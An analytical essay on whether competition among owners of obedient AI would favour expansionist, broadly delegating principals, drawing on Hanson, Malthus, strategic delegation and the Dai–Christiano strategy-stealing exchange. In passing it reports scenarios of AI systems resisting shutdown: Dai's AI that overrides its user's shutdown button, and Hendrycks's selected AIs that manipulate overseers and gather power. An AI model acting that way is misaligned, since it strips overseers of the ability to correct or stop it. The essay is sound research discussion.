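# Would expansionist and widely delegating actors outcompete patient and reflective ones if all AI were obedient?

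## What it means for one principal to outcompete another

Research on the long-run dangers of artificial intelligence deals mostly with AI systems that might pursue aims nobody gave them. A smaller body of work in philosophy, economics and evolutionary theory assumes that every AI system does what its owner wants. The owners would still differ. Some people, firms and states want to grow as large as they can, while others are content with what they have. Some would let AI systems run nearly everything, while others would insist on approving each large decision or would stop for decades to think about what they want. If these differences affect how fast each owner gains wealth and power, the fastest-growing owners could come to control the long-term future, even if no AI ever disobeyed and hardly anyone would have chosen that result.

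A principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, a definition the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set out in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). The definition concerns the system's motives, not its competence. On Christiano's account, an assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges is still aligned if he thought the employer liked apples. An aligned system can overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one. It will also try to find out what its principal wants, and will weigh the importance of a question against the annoyance of an interruption.

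An AI can be intent-aligned whether or not its principal's wishes are wise or good. Christiano separates the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing from the problem of working out which thing is right, so an intent-aligned AI serving a conqueror helps with the conquest. He also concedes that "what the principal wants" is the least clear part of the definition. It is even less clear when the principal is a state whose ministries disagree.

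In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why competition would continue even if alignment were solved. He separates labour, the values that direct the labour, and the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to watch over their children, the guard provides the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. Carlsmith expects machines to eventually beat biological humans at almost every kind of work. Human values could survive that, since AI systems could do the work on their behalf. But particular values might still lose if they slow down whoever holds them. A principal who refuses to lie, for instance, can't use strategies that depend on lying. Solving alignment removes the extra difficulty of getting an AI to pursue a given goal, but not any disadvantage that comes from the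 goal itself.

### Four traits that come apart

It is tempting to sort principals into the aggressive and the cautious. That sorting runs together four traits.

An expansionist principal values growth in its resources, numbers or territory for its own sake. Wanting resources is not enough to make a principal expansionist, because nearly every ambitious principal wants them for something. Carlsmith contrasts an imaginary agent that gathers resources to make paperclips with one whose values are "locust-like", which has growing and consuming as its final goal. Someone who watched only their early growth might not be able to tell them apart.

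A patient principal gives outcomes far in the future nearly the weight of outcomes now.

Breadth of delegation is how many decisions, and how large, a principal lets AI systems make without human approval. The AI's motives are the same whether delegation is broad or narrow. Keeping delegation narrow may be difficult. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano pointed out that a principal who declines to delegate to AI may have nothing else as efficient to delegate to. He was talking about misaligned systems, but the point applies at least as well to obedient ones, because their owners have less reason to avoid delegating to them.

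A reflective principal delays or limits action in order to work out what it ought to want.

Expansionism, broad delegation, patience and reflectiveness can combine in many ways. A foundation that plans to spend its money in the year 2500 is patient, and may therefore reinvest all its returns and grow faster than a firm whose owners want it to grow but also spend its profits on luxuries. A government that wants its neighbours' land but requires a general to approve each operation its AI systems plan is expansionist but delegates narrowly. A retired couple who let an AI run their savings, house and diary delegate broadly but want no more than they already have. A monastery could delegate the management of its endowment to AI while the monks spend a century debating what the money is for.

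Patience and reflection are the easiest pair to confuse because both can involve waiting. A patient principal that is sure of its aims has no reason to delay growth, but a reflective one may delay it for fear that growing would commit it to something it would later regret. Carlsmith counts this hesitation among the ways good values could lose. An agent that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering goes ahead with it, even if it would have objected after a moment's thought.

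So an argument that one of these traits speeds up growth does not apply automatically to the other three. If delegating broadly speeds up growth but wanting growth does not, the winners are the actors who trust machines most, and these may include the monastery.

### Losing share and losing ground

A principal is displaced when it loses influence to others that grow faster. The displacement is relative if only its share of the total falls, and absolute if its own holdings fall. A country whose economy grows by 1% a year in a world growing by 3% suffers relative displacement even as its citizens get richer.

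The spread of farming is the standard historical case of absolute displacement. According to Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farming drew more food from a given area than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers over land. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change if anyone had been able to choose. The hunter-gatherers who took up farming are a less clear case of displacement, because they lost their way of life but survived and perhaps kept some land. A trait can spread because its holders grow or because others adopt it, and only growth at others' expense counts as displacement here.

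How much relative displacement matters depends on what a principal wants. Someone who wants a comfortable house loses little when others grow rich faster, but someone who wants a say in how humanity uses other star systems could lose nearly everything, because that say depends on their weight relative to everyone else. The two kinds of displacement also become the same if growth ever stops. A principal's holdings equal its share multiplied by the total, so any loss of share would then reduce its holdings.

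### The arithmetic of shares

Suppose group A's resources grow at a steady rate *a* and everyone else's at a steady rate *b*, both compounding continuously. After *t* years A's resources have multiplied by e^(*at*) and the others' by e^(*bt*). Dividing one by the other gives the odds of A's share, meaning A's share over the share of everybody else:

odds after *t* years = initial odds × e^((*a* − *b*) × *t*)

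The two growth rates enter the equation only through their difference. Biologists use the same equation for competing cells, and *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* derives it for two cell lines that grow exponentially without affecting each other.

A group with 1% of all resources and a growth advantage of 2 percentage points starts with odds of 1 to 99. It holds half of all resources when the odds reach 1 to 1, so the exponential has to equal 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so this takes about 4.6 / 0.02 = 230 years. With an advantage of 20 points, it takes about 23 years. The table gives the years to reach half for other cases.

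| Starting share | 0.1-point advantage | 2-point advantage | 20-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,197 | 110 | 11 |
| 1% | 4,595 | 230 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 6,907 | 345 | 35 |
| One millionth | 13,816 | 691 | 69 |

The starting share matters less than the growth advantage. If a group grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest, starting with a tenth as much delays it by about 115 years in reaching a given share, whereas a tenth of the growth advantage makes it take ten times as long. The process is also easy to miss while it is under way, because after a century the group that began with 1% and grows 2 points faster still has only about 7%.

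The displacement could be only relative, or it could also be absolute. If the slower group grows by 1% a year and the faster by 3%, the slower group's share falls from 99% to half in 230 years while its holdings grow tenfold. If the slower group instead shrinks by 1% a year and the faster grows by 1%, the slower group's share falls at the same rate, but it loses nine-tenths of its holdings over the same period.

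The calculation is weakest in assuming that the advantage is steady. If it varies, the outcome depends on its sum over the years. A group that starts with 1%, has a 20-point advantage for five years and then loses it ends up with about 2.7% and stays there. A brief lead from adopting a technology early would therefore do little unless it were renewed, and an advantage would be hard to keep for 230 years.

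Principals also trade with, tax, fight and copy each other, whereas the derivation assumes they don't affect each other. Copying in particular shrinks the gap, and crowding can shrink it too. According to *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, the gap stays constant even though growth slows as a population fills its space, if the type that grows faster at first can also sustain larger numbers once space is short. Principals may not meet this condition, because one that is quick to seize open territory may not do well once all of it is claimed.

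### Selection among principals

A growth advantage that lasts for centuries must outlive the people who first had it, so the question becomes one about natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reviews three conditions for it stated by the biologist Richard Lewontin, along with their critics. Individuals must vary. The variation must be partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents. Different variants must also survive and reproduce at different rates.

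Some writers on AI risk apply these conditions to AI systems themselves. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes many developers making many different systems, with competition determining which characteristics become common. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) adds that AI agents differ in their algorithms, data and computing power, that later agents are adapted from earlier ones, and that those that are more accurate, cheaper or better at preserving themselves tend to replace humans and other AIs. If every AI is intent-aligned, the competitors that matter are the principals. Cheaper systems would still spread because customers prefer them, but they would carry out their buyers' wishes.

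Among principals, variation means differences in the four traits, and growth in resources takes the place of births. Inheritance is whatever keeps a trait attached to those resources over time, such as children and wills for a person, a charter and hiring habits for a firm, or schools and a constitution for a state. AI systems could also do this by continuing to direct a principal's wealth according to its wishes after the people who first held those wishes are dead.

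Natural selection fits competition between principals better than it may seem to. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that inheritance doesn't require faithful copying. Offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble random members of another generation. He also shows why the speed of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. In his example, individuals of two types each split into two, but one type splits every day and the other every second day. All individuals have the same number of offspring, yet the first type takes over because it doubles daily while the second multiplies by only about 1.41 a day.

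A harder objection is that states and firms mostly persist and grow, and seldom reproduce. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which no one reproduces and one type dies off faster, and he is inclined to call this only part of natural selection. Other philosophers have tried to account for natural selection without reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2021 proposal by Papale that relies on differences in fitness and on inheritance at the level of the population. Whether the process counts as natural selection matters little for the future of principals, because the share formula applies to a firm that never dies just as it does to a dynasty.

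The more important cases are those in which the conditions hold and nothing changes. Sometimes each type does better when it is rare, and the population settles at a stable mixture. For example, cautious principals might prosper by buying reckless ones' assets after a crash, which would pay best when there were many reckless principals. Inheritance can also offset faster growth, as when expansionists leave the largest fortunes to heirs who would rather spend them. And some growth is only luck. Carlsmith observes that players of the card game War can't be ranked, because chance decides every round, and he doubts that such a contest counts as competition. One kind of principal outcompetes another when the trait that distinguishes it makes it grow faster.

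People who have thought about whether this would happen hold roughly five views, and some hold more than one.

- Competition selects for expansion, because principals who want growth above all else will put more into it than those who want their resources for some other use.
- The principals who delegate most will win, because waiting for human approval costs time, and Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating supervision of AI delegates*, see an early and limited case of this speed advantage in high-frequency trading.
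- Cautious principals can copy the winning strategy and decide later what to do with the proceeds, which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption.
- Property rights and law let slow growers keep what they own however large their neighbours become, so that any displacement stays relative.
- Competition itself must be limited, and Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without a world government, strong coordination among several powers or a strong advantage for defenders.

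## The view that competition selects for expansion

The simplest case for this view needs only the share formula. Suppose every principal earns the same yearly return on what it owns, and principals differ only in how much of that return they reinvest rather than spend on things like cathedrals or moral philosophy. If the return is 5%, a principal that reinvests nine-tenths of it grows by 4.5% a year, while one that reinvests half grows by 2.5%. On the earlier arithmetic, that 2-point advantage takes a group from 1% of all wealth to half in about 230 years, without any fighting or cheating. If AI raised returns to 50% a year, the same reinvestment rates would produce that shift in a tenth of the time.

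Many who hold this view also claim that competition will eventually reduce the competitors to bare survival. This claim comes from Malthus, and it depends on extra assumptions that are less likely to hold if all AI is obedient.

### The Malthusian model

Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He started from two assumptions, which *The Malthusian Trap* quotes: people need food, and sexual desire will stay roughly as strong as it is. Textbook versions of his model add that land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less food than the one before. A bare version sets

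income per head = technology ÷ √population

and lets the population grow whenever income per head is above subsistence, the level at which parents just manage to replace themselves. The square root is only a convenient choice. Any rule under which crowding lowers income gives the same kind of result.

On a hypothetical island, 1,000 people have large families and an income per head of four times subsistence. Each time the population doubles, income per head falls by about 29%, so at 16,000 people it reaches subsistence and growth stops. At 2% growth a year, this would take about 140 years. If someone then invents a plough that doubles the harvest at any given population, income per head doubles at first, but the population grows to 64,000 and each islander is as poor as before.

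The islanders escape the trap if technology improves fast enough. In this model, income per head grows at the rate of technological progress minus half the rate of population growth. If the population can't grow by more than 2% a year, any progress above 1% a year makes people steadily richer. Incomes in much of the world have risen for about two centuries, so people can stay out of the trap for a while.

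Assadi suspects that the escape is temporary. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per head must eventually stop rising, and population growth could then bring it back down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious sect that kept growing although many members left. In the figures he cites, Hutterite women had nine children on average. He thinks Malthus would eventually be right if present conditions stayed the same.

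Once the island is full, one family can add members only if another has fewer, so any relative displacement is absolute too.

### Copying minds

Humans reproduce slowly enough for technology to outpace population growth, but software could multiply too fast for that. If the population in the model above doubled every month, technology would have to improve 64-fold every year to keep income per head constant.

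In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson analyzes how cheap copying of minds could change an economy. An upload is a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. A new copy needs no childhood or training, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers for them. Hanson expects a population explosion if copying is fast, cheap and painless, and if enough uploads want copies, can pay for them and have permission to make them.

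His example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether its earnings would cover some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan from its salary. Each new copy lowers contract lawyers' wages a little, and the copying continues until wages reach her minimum. Other lawyers can't stop this by declining to copy themselves, because a few willing uploads are enough, provided they are too many to collude. There are then more contract lawyers than ever, a large fraction of them copies of her, but many of the original lawyers have lost their jobs.

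Wages can collapse in this way while total income rises. Suppose that lawyers' pay, like the islanders' income, falls with the square root of their number. If the number of lawyers grows a hundredfold, each earns a tenth as much as before, but together they earn ten times as much. Part of that goes to whoever financed the copies. Hanson concludes that people with diversified investments could stop working and still get richer, and that governments should tax copying and compensate the losers rather than ban it. But he writes that people who don't want many copies of themselves should get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage", which would be displaced in relative but not absolute terms.

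Hanson also asks which values would spread. Lenders would look for capable people willing to work for very little, since they are most likely to repay, so a handful of early uploads with extreme values could soon account for most of the population. These uploads would tend to accept gambles in which a copy would probably go broke and face deletion but might earn a huge return. But selection favours whatever earns the highest return over the long run, so Hanson expects lineages to keep any leisure that makes them more productive and drop the rest, rather than become as poor as possible. Uploads who copy themselves wildly because they enjoy having copies would become more numerous at first but lose out later. Hanson's argument therefore supports the view that competition selects for heavy reinvestment, but it is at best ambiguous about whether competition selects for a love of growth for its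 own sake.

He later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which wages fall to little more than the cost of running an em, his name for an upload. The economist Bryan Caplan, an admirer of his work, wrote for Econlib (2016) that even if one grants the technology, the book's reasoning from it isn't very rigorous.

Hanson assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, which now looks doubtful. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he reported that veteran AI researchers typically put the previous 20 years of progress at 5 to 10% of the distance to human abilities, a pace that implied two to four centuries of work. AI has since progressed much faster, and nobody has uploaded a human brain. His argument about copying still applies because AI systems are software too.

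However, obedient AI changes who ends up poor. A copied lawyer works for herself, so wages can fall only to the minimum income she needs. An intent-aligned AI lawyer works for its principal, who will run another copy whenever it earns more than it costs. Competition among many such owners still pushes the price of legal work down toward the running cost, which human lawyers still can't live on, but the owners may be very rich. Hanson noted this difference in 1994, comparing loyal human-level AIs to a hundred slaves as skilled as their owner and remarking that the owner would have hardly any point in working.

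### Giving up what doesn't pay

Competition might still force rich owners to focus mostly on growth. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argues that many activities people value for their own sake, such as art, humour and play, may have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce but won't necessarily keep doing so. If these activities take time and energy without providing a competitive advantage, those who abandon them will outgrow those who don't.

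Assadi extends the argument to digital minds, which might become more focused on work or more afraid of underperforming, and lose other traits the way whales lost their feet. In an extreme case, taken from Bostrom, they stop being conscious because consciousness doesn't help them compete. Following Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), he also describes space settlers who use resources only to reproduce and claim more territory, and who gradually replace everyone who has other plans.

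The best-known version comes from the psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander uses Moloch, a god whose worshippers supposedly sacrificed their children, as a name for competition that leads everyone to give up something they value for an advantage that disappears once others do the same. He imagines rats arriving on an island with plenty of food. They lounge and make art until their population reaches ten thousand and food runs short. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time foraging. Slightly fewer of its members die in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art.

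The rats lose everything because any rat that spends effort on something other than survival risks starving. Alexander accepts that most real competition is milder. Scientific journals that can't switch to more reliable methods are in one of the traps he describes, but nobody involved is close to subsistence. He names four things that restrain such traps: spare resources, physical limits on how hard people can be driven, the need to please customers and voters, and coordination. He worries that technology will weaken these restraints, and copied minds are an obvious way to use up spare resources.

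If all AI were obedient, the need to please customers might last longer than he feared, because human owners would still decide what to buy. But that need wouldn't protect an owner's share, because an owner who spends heavily on art keeps human or artificial artists in business and still falls behind one who buys factories.

Later writers share the worry and use the same vocabulary. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith restates the problem for a world that has solved alignment, with locust-like agents instead of starving rats. *“Moloch's bargain”?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the name of an AI paper reported in October 2025 to Alexander's essay.

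In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson makes the bolder prediction that, with enough further selection, our descendants, biological or artificial, will know that they value having more descendants and little else. Evolution has left humans with a jumble of desires that happened to produce descendants in past environments. When environments keep changing, he argues, a creature that knows it wants descendants and works out how to get them will do better than one that relies on inherited habits.

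Hanson doesn't think a government would prevent this merely by regulating reproduction, because selection would then favour whoever gained most influence over the government. Selection among whole communities would have the same result. Someone can decline to compete and spend their resources on what they value now, but people like them will make up a shrinking share of the future. Hanson sees only one way out, a government strong enough to stop evolution or slow it drastically, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would be too harmful.

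Hanson has since partly changed his mind. *More On Evolved Values* compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression. People profess values partly to show which coalition they belong to, and different coalitions need different values, so the professed values of our descendants may be closer to ours than he had thought. The change in his view is limited, because what people do could still serve reproduction whatever they profess. Hanson adds that the gap between professed values and actions has to narrow when others can watch decisions closely. Instructions to an AI system may be easier to inspect than human motives, so owners of obedient AI could find it harder to profess one thing and pursue another.

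A postscript to the 2021 piece concedes that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them the behaviour that maximises reproduction also serves other values. Hanson doubts that anyone could sustain such an outcome for long.

### Farming as a historical test

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The spread of farming is his main evidence that competition has done this before. Jared Diamond (1999) suggested in *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race* that farming may have been humanity's greatest blunder. Assadi objects to the word "mistake" because Stone Age people could not coordinate across continents, so nobody ever made the choice. He says only that competition between communities is a plausible interpretation of the evidence.

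The strongest genetic evidence for his view comes from Europe. Ancient DNA shows that the continent's first farmers descended mostly from migrants from Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, so farming spread there largely because farmers moved and multiplied. They also mixed with local foragers, in some places after living near them for many centuries.

South-west Asia, where some of the earliest farming began, fits this view less well. Several genetically distinct local populations took up farming there, and people gathered and tended wild cereals for a very long time before they depended on domesticated ones. They adopted farming or drifted into it, and rival farmers can't have forced the first adopters to do so. Skeletons from many early farming sites show poorer health, but the pattern varies by region.

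The European case is good evidence that a practice can spread because the people who use it multiply faster than their neighbours, even if it makes individual lives worse. The claim that hardly anyone wanted farming is much harder to establish, since nobody knows what the first farmers thought they were gaining.

Assadi also responds to the objection that modern societies don't look like the product of ruthless selection. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hurt their economies. He argues that technology changes too quickly for selection to finish. By the time one set of institutions has begun to displace others, a new technology has changed which institutions do best. If technological progress slowed down, the institutions that do best would have time to spread.

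### When the competitors own obedient AI

Owners would sink to Malthusian subsistence only if their number grew faster than output. Obedient AI speeds up output growth but doesn't in itself create more owners, since a firm with a million AI workers is still one firm. The number of owners could explode if people uploaded themselves and made copies freely, or if the law let AI systems own property themselves. Hanson doubts that bans on copying would work for long. A ban in one country would leave others free to develop the technology, and even a world government might miss secret copying. Rules about who may own property might be easier to enforce, because a secret copy that can't legally own anything would have trouble accumulating wealth.

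Rivalry could make owners poorer even if their number never rose. In a model of Easter Island, de la Croix and Dottori (2008) describe two clans that bargain over how to divide what they have and go to war if they can't agree. Each clan's chance of winning equals its share of the island's adults. If each clan has 1,000 adults, their chances are even. If one grows to 1,500, its chance rises to 60%, and it can demand more in negotiations even without a war. If the other clan then grows to match, the chances are even again, and 3,000 adults have to live on an island that used to support 2,000.

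The two clans need not value growth for its own sake, and they don't have children just because food is plentiful. Their competition is negative-sum, because both would be better off if they could agree to stay small. If military robots took the place of adults, two states with perfectly obedient AI could end up in the same position, each spending a growing share of its income to keep up with the other. Their losses would depend on how well numbers predict victory, since a small state can safely stay small where defence is easy.

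Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* places the competition among the AI systems themselves. He expects selection to produce selfish AIs, meaning ones that spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. In his story, companies give their AI agents goals and constraints. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it tends to do better and companies copy it more often. Later generations manipulate their overseers, gather power and resist shutdown. Selection could act over millions of generations within a human lifetime.

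Much of this story no longer applies if every AI is intent-aligned. An intent-aligned AI doesn't manipulate its principal into giving it more freedom, and it multiplies only when a principal wants more copies. The speed of AI generations also matters less, because the wealth belongs to the owners, who replace one another much more slowly than AIs do.

Hendrycks's argument about constraints still holds if all AI is obedient, because in his story companies choose the constraints, and less responsible companies choose weaker ones. An obedient AI will follow the law for one owner and only avoid getting caught breaking it for another. If the second owner makes more money after paying any fines, it can run more AI systems the following year, and its way of doing business spreads even though none of those systems has goals of its own.

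But willingness to cut corners and desire to expand are different traits. A family firm with no ambition to grow may still cheat, while an expansionist state may keep its treaties because other states trade more with partners they trust. Hendrycks's argument therefore implies an advantage for expansionists only where they are also readier to drop constraints. He also expects companies to stop checking their AI systems' decisions after months or years without needing to correct them, because checking costs money. Even owners who don't want to grow face this pressure if rivals can undercut them by removing human approval.

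## The view that principals who delegate most will win

Requiring human approval costs a principal money and slows it down, increasingly so as AI gets faster. It may also prevent the principal from making commitments that rivals believe, and it rules out any plan too complicated for a person to follow. A principal that delegates broadly avoids these problems, even if its AI is perfectly obedient and it has no particular desire to grow. If the advantage is large enough, the principals that stop requiring approval first will outcompete the rest.

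### Waiting for approval

Suppose a company takes 100 days to design a product, and for 10 of those days all work waits while people decide whether to go ahead. If AI does the other 90 days of work ten times faster, that work takes 9 days and the whole design takes 19, which makes the company about 5.3 times as fast as before. If the AI is a thousand times faster, its part takes about two hours, but the design still takes just over 10 days. The company can't get beyond ten times its original speed, however fast the AI becomes.

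In general, if people take a share *f* of the original time and AI does everything else *s* times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

As *s* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches 1/*f*. The limit is 10 times if people take 10% of the original time and 100 times if they take 1%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only some of the work can be split among processors.

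| Speed of the AI | Speed-up if people take 10% of the time | If people take 1% | If people take none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Waiting for human approval therefore becomes a greater disadvantage as AI gets faster. If AI works ten times faster than people, a company that never waits is less than twice as fast as one that keeps its 10 days of human decisions. If AI works a thousand times faster, the company that never waits is about a hundred times as fast. An approval rule that barely slowed a company when the company adopted it could become ruinous even if the rule stays the same.

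A company can keep people involved without losing this much time by approving many decisions at once, or by letting its AI work on something else while it waits for an answer. Both methods lower the share *f*, which counts only the time when work has to stop. They are harder to use when each step depends on the last, as in a fast-moving negotiation or a battle.

Other delays, such as waiting for concrete to set or for the results of a drug trial, also limit what a company gains by dropping approval. If such delays take half of the original time and human decisions take another 10%, the work can go at most about 1.7 times as fast with approval and twice as fast without it, so dropping approval makes the company at most 20% faster. Even so, if growth rose in proportion to speed, a 20% gain would raise a company's growth from 10% a year to 12%, and that 2-point advantage is enough to greatly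 increase its share over a couple of centuries.

The formula counts human approval only as a delay, although people sometimes catch serious mistakes when they review work. It also measures how fast work gets done rather than growth, and a company that designs products ten times faster won't grow ten times faster unless customers want that many products.

### Giving up the right to change course

John Vickers (1985) and then Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) worked out why an owner who cares only about profit might order a manager to pursue something else. Economists now call this strategic delegation. In the simplest version, two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The highest price anyone would pay (*a*) is $60 above the cost of making a unit (*c*), and the price falls from *a* by $1 for every unit the firms produce between them.

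A firm that wants only profit does best by subtracting its rival's output from 60 and producing half of the remainder. If both firms do this, each makes 20 units. The price is then $20 above cost, and each firm earns $400.

Now suppose one owner tells its manager to pursue sales as well as profit, and the rival can see the instruction. The manager makes 30 units. Matching that output would lower the price further and leave the rival worse off, so the rival cuts its output to 15. The price is now $15 above cost, and the first firm earns $450 while its rival earns $225. If both owners give this instruction, each firm makes 24 units at $12 above cost and earns $288.

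| Who tells a manager to chase sales | Earnings in dollars | Earnings as a fraction of (*a* − *c*)² |
|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 400 each | 1/9 each |
| One owner | 450 for that owner, 225 for the other | 1/8 and 1/16 |
| Both owners | 288 each | 2/25 each |

Each owner earns more by ordering its manager to chase sales, whatever the other owner does. It earns $450 instead of $400 if the other doesn't give that order, and $288 instead of $225 if the other does. But if both give it, each earns $288, less than the original $400, so the competition is negative-sum for the owners. Their customers benefit because they get 48 units instead of 40 and pay less for each.

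Like the Easter Island clans, the owners don't have to value growth for its own sake. They order expansion because of its effect on the rival, so a market full of firms chasing sales may contain no expansionist principals.

The owner needs a manager because it would be tempted to abandon its own plan. Once the rival has cut its output to 15 units, the first owner would earn about $506 by making 22.5 units, compared with $450 by making 30. A rival who expected this change wouldn't have cut its output so far. The owner can make its promise to keep making 30 units convincing by handing the decision to a manager, but not if it still approves every production decision.

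An obedient AI may be bad at committing to high output, because it tries to do what its principal wants, and the principal will want to make fewer units once the rival has backed down. To get the advantage, the principal would have to tell the AI to follow the original instruction even if the principal later objects, and rivals would have to believe that it would. So the advantage goes to principals who give up the right to intervene, which is a more drastic step than leaving an AI unsupervised. Rivals might find the promise easier to believe if it were written in software they could inspect. If they can't see the instruction, they have no reason to cut output, and the principal who ordered extra sales loses money.

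The result also depends on what the firms compete over. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms set prices for similar but not identical products, owners want managers who hold back on sales, because a firm that keeps its own price high encourages its rival to do the same. Owners can gain by committing to delegate whether firms compete on quantity or price, but they gain from telling managers to pursue growth only when firms compete on quantity.

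When only one owner delegates, it earns twice as much as its rival and will outgrow it if both reinvest the same fraction. Once both delegate, they are poorer than before, but neither gains on the other.

### Plans the owner can't follow

Some strategies may be unavailable to anyone who insists on understanding them first. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI risk, argued this in an exchange in the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which defends the view that cautious actors can copy a rival's winning strategy. Dai and Christiano were discussing a rival AI with its own aims. If all AI is obedient, the rival is instead another principal who gives an AI a goal and lets it plan freely.

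Dai worried that people make mistakes about how to get what they want, such as failing to grasp a subtle strategy, and that an AI that respects their preferences about what to do next will act on those mistakes. It would then do much worse than an AI that understood the person's real goals and worked out for itself how to reach them. Dai therefore saw a basic tension between deferring to a user and competing successfully over the long run.

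Christiano replied that he was thinking of much broader instructions than to start a car company because car companies are supposed to be profitable. His user tells the AI to make money and make sure the user stays in control of the company, or better still to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want".

Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing described far more limited assistants. They would learn that someone wanted an appointment on Tuesday, or wanted to fix a bug without creating new ones, and wouldn't pursue short-term goals wildly different from the user's own. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that such an AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it could compete.

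Christiano answered that the limited assistants were a step in training, and that the finished system would learn from an even smarter AI and know as much as any rival about which resources are useful. It would also act on what its user would want on reflection, which may differ from what the user says. People often can't tell which resources will serve their long-term goals, but they still want their AI to gather those resources.

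This makes it less clear who is in charge. Another participant, riceissa, pointed out that people change their minds about many things when they reflect, so an AI that follows their reflective preferences is likely to make them unhappy now. Dai gave the example of an AI that resists when its user tries to use the shutdown button, because it has concluded that the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano agreed that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that doesn't always accept correction, but he suggested that it might be wise to make AI accept correction anyway, in case something had gone wrong.

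Dai also asked how an AI could plan as well as its rival without a long-term goal to plan for. Christiano answered that it would look for whatever is good for its user. Even if it understood nothing about the user, it could look for a strategy useful for many different goals. It might, for example, get into a good position to influence the world and later ask the user how to use that influence. Dai wondered what would happen if the user didn't realise that something was valuable, such as a strategic location, a reputation or a technology that takes years to develop. Christiano thought the user needn't know why it was valuable. If the user expects that what others are gathering will prove more useful, an AI serving that user should gather it too.

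Dai's last example was a game of chess against a superhuman AI. A player may know that the AI is getting into better positions and still have no idea how to respond. The player's only hope is to let their own AI make every decision, with winning as its only aim. Christiano had already said he probably wouldn't have time to continue, and the exchange ends there.

The chess example is a convincing argument for broad delegation. A player who wants to approve each move will lose to one who doesn't, even if both have equally good and equally obedient software. The player who hands over every move also gives up nothing that matters to them, because the AI wins the game for them. Christiano's cautious user is in much the same position, leaving nearly all decisions about means to the AI and keeping the decisions about ends. So on his account, too, someone who is cautious about what to use influence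 for must still delegate very broadly to acquire it.

An owner may have options between approving every step and approving none. Dai distinguished actions that a person can understand from actions that a person can evaluate, perhaps by having other AI systems examine the reasoning and return a score. An AI limited to steps its owner understands can't carry out a superhuman strategy, but it might if the owner only had to be able to evaluate each step. If all AI is obedient, the owner also has good reason to trust these evaluators, which would be much faster than a committee.

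Letting an AI choose its methods is harder for principals who care how it gets results. Winning at chess harms nobody, but a plan to dominate an industry might involve lies or cruelty that the principal would have vetoed. Principals can forbid such methods in advance, but only the ones they think of.

### When institutions stop needing people

An individual owner who has delegated everything can, in principle, take decisions back. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that whole societies may find this much harder. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they couldn't function without human participation. As AI becomes better than people at work, decision-making, art and even companionship, firms and governments come under pressure to use fewer people, and those that resist lose out to rivals. This can happen through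 small improvements in AI, without any AI seeking power.

The pressures also reinforce one another. A government could try to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. And if most tax revenue comes from AI profits, the government has less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI follow its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to stop people from losing influence. They think the loss could be permanent and could even lead to human extinction.

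David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, applied the argument to democracy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He credits democracy to competition between nations rather than moral enlightenment, because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies. If AI could do the work of soldiers and employees, that pressure would disappear, and countries that neglected their citizens might even outcompete those that didn't. This would weaken democracy less if people won much of it by other means, such as revolt or persuasion.

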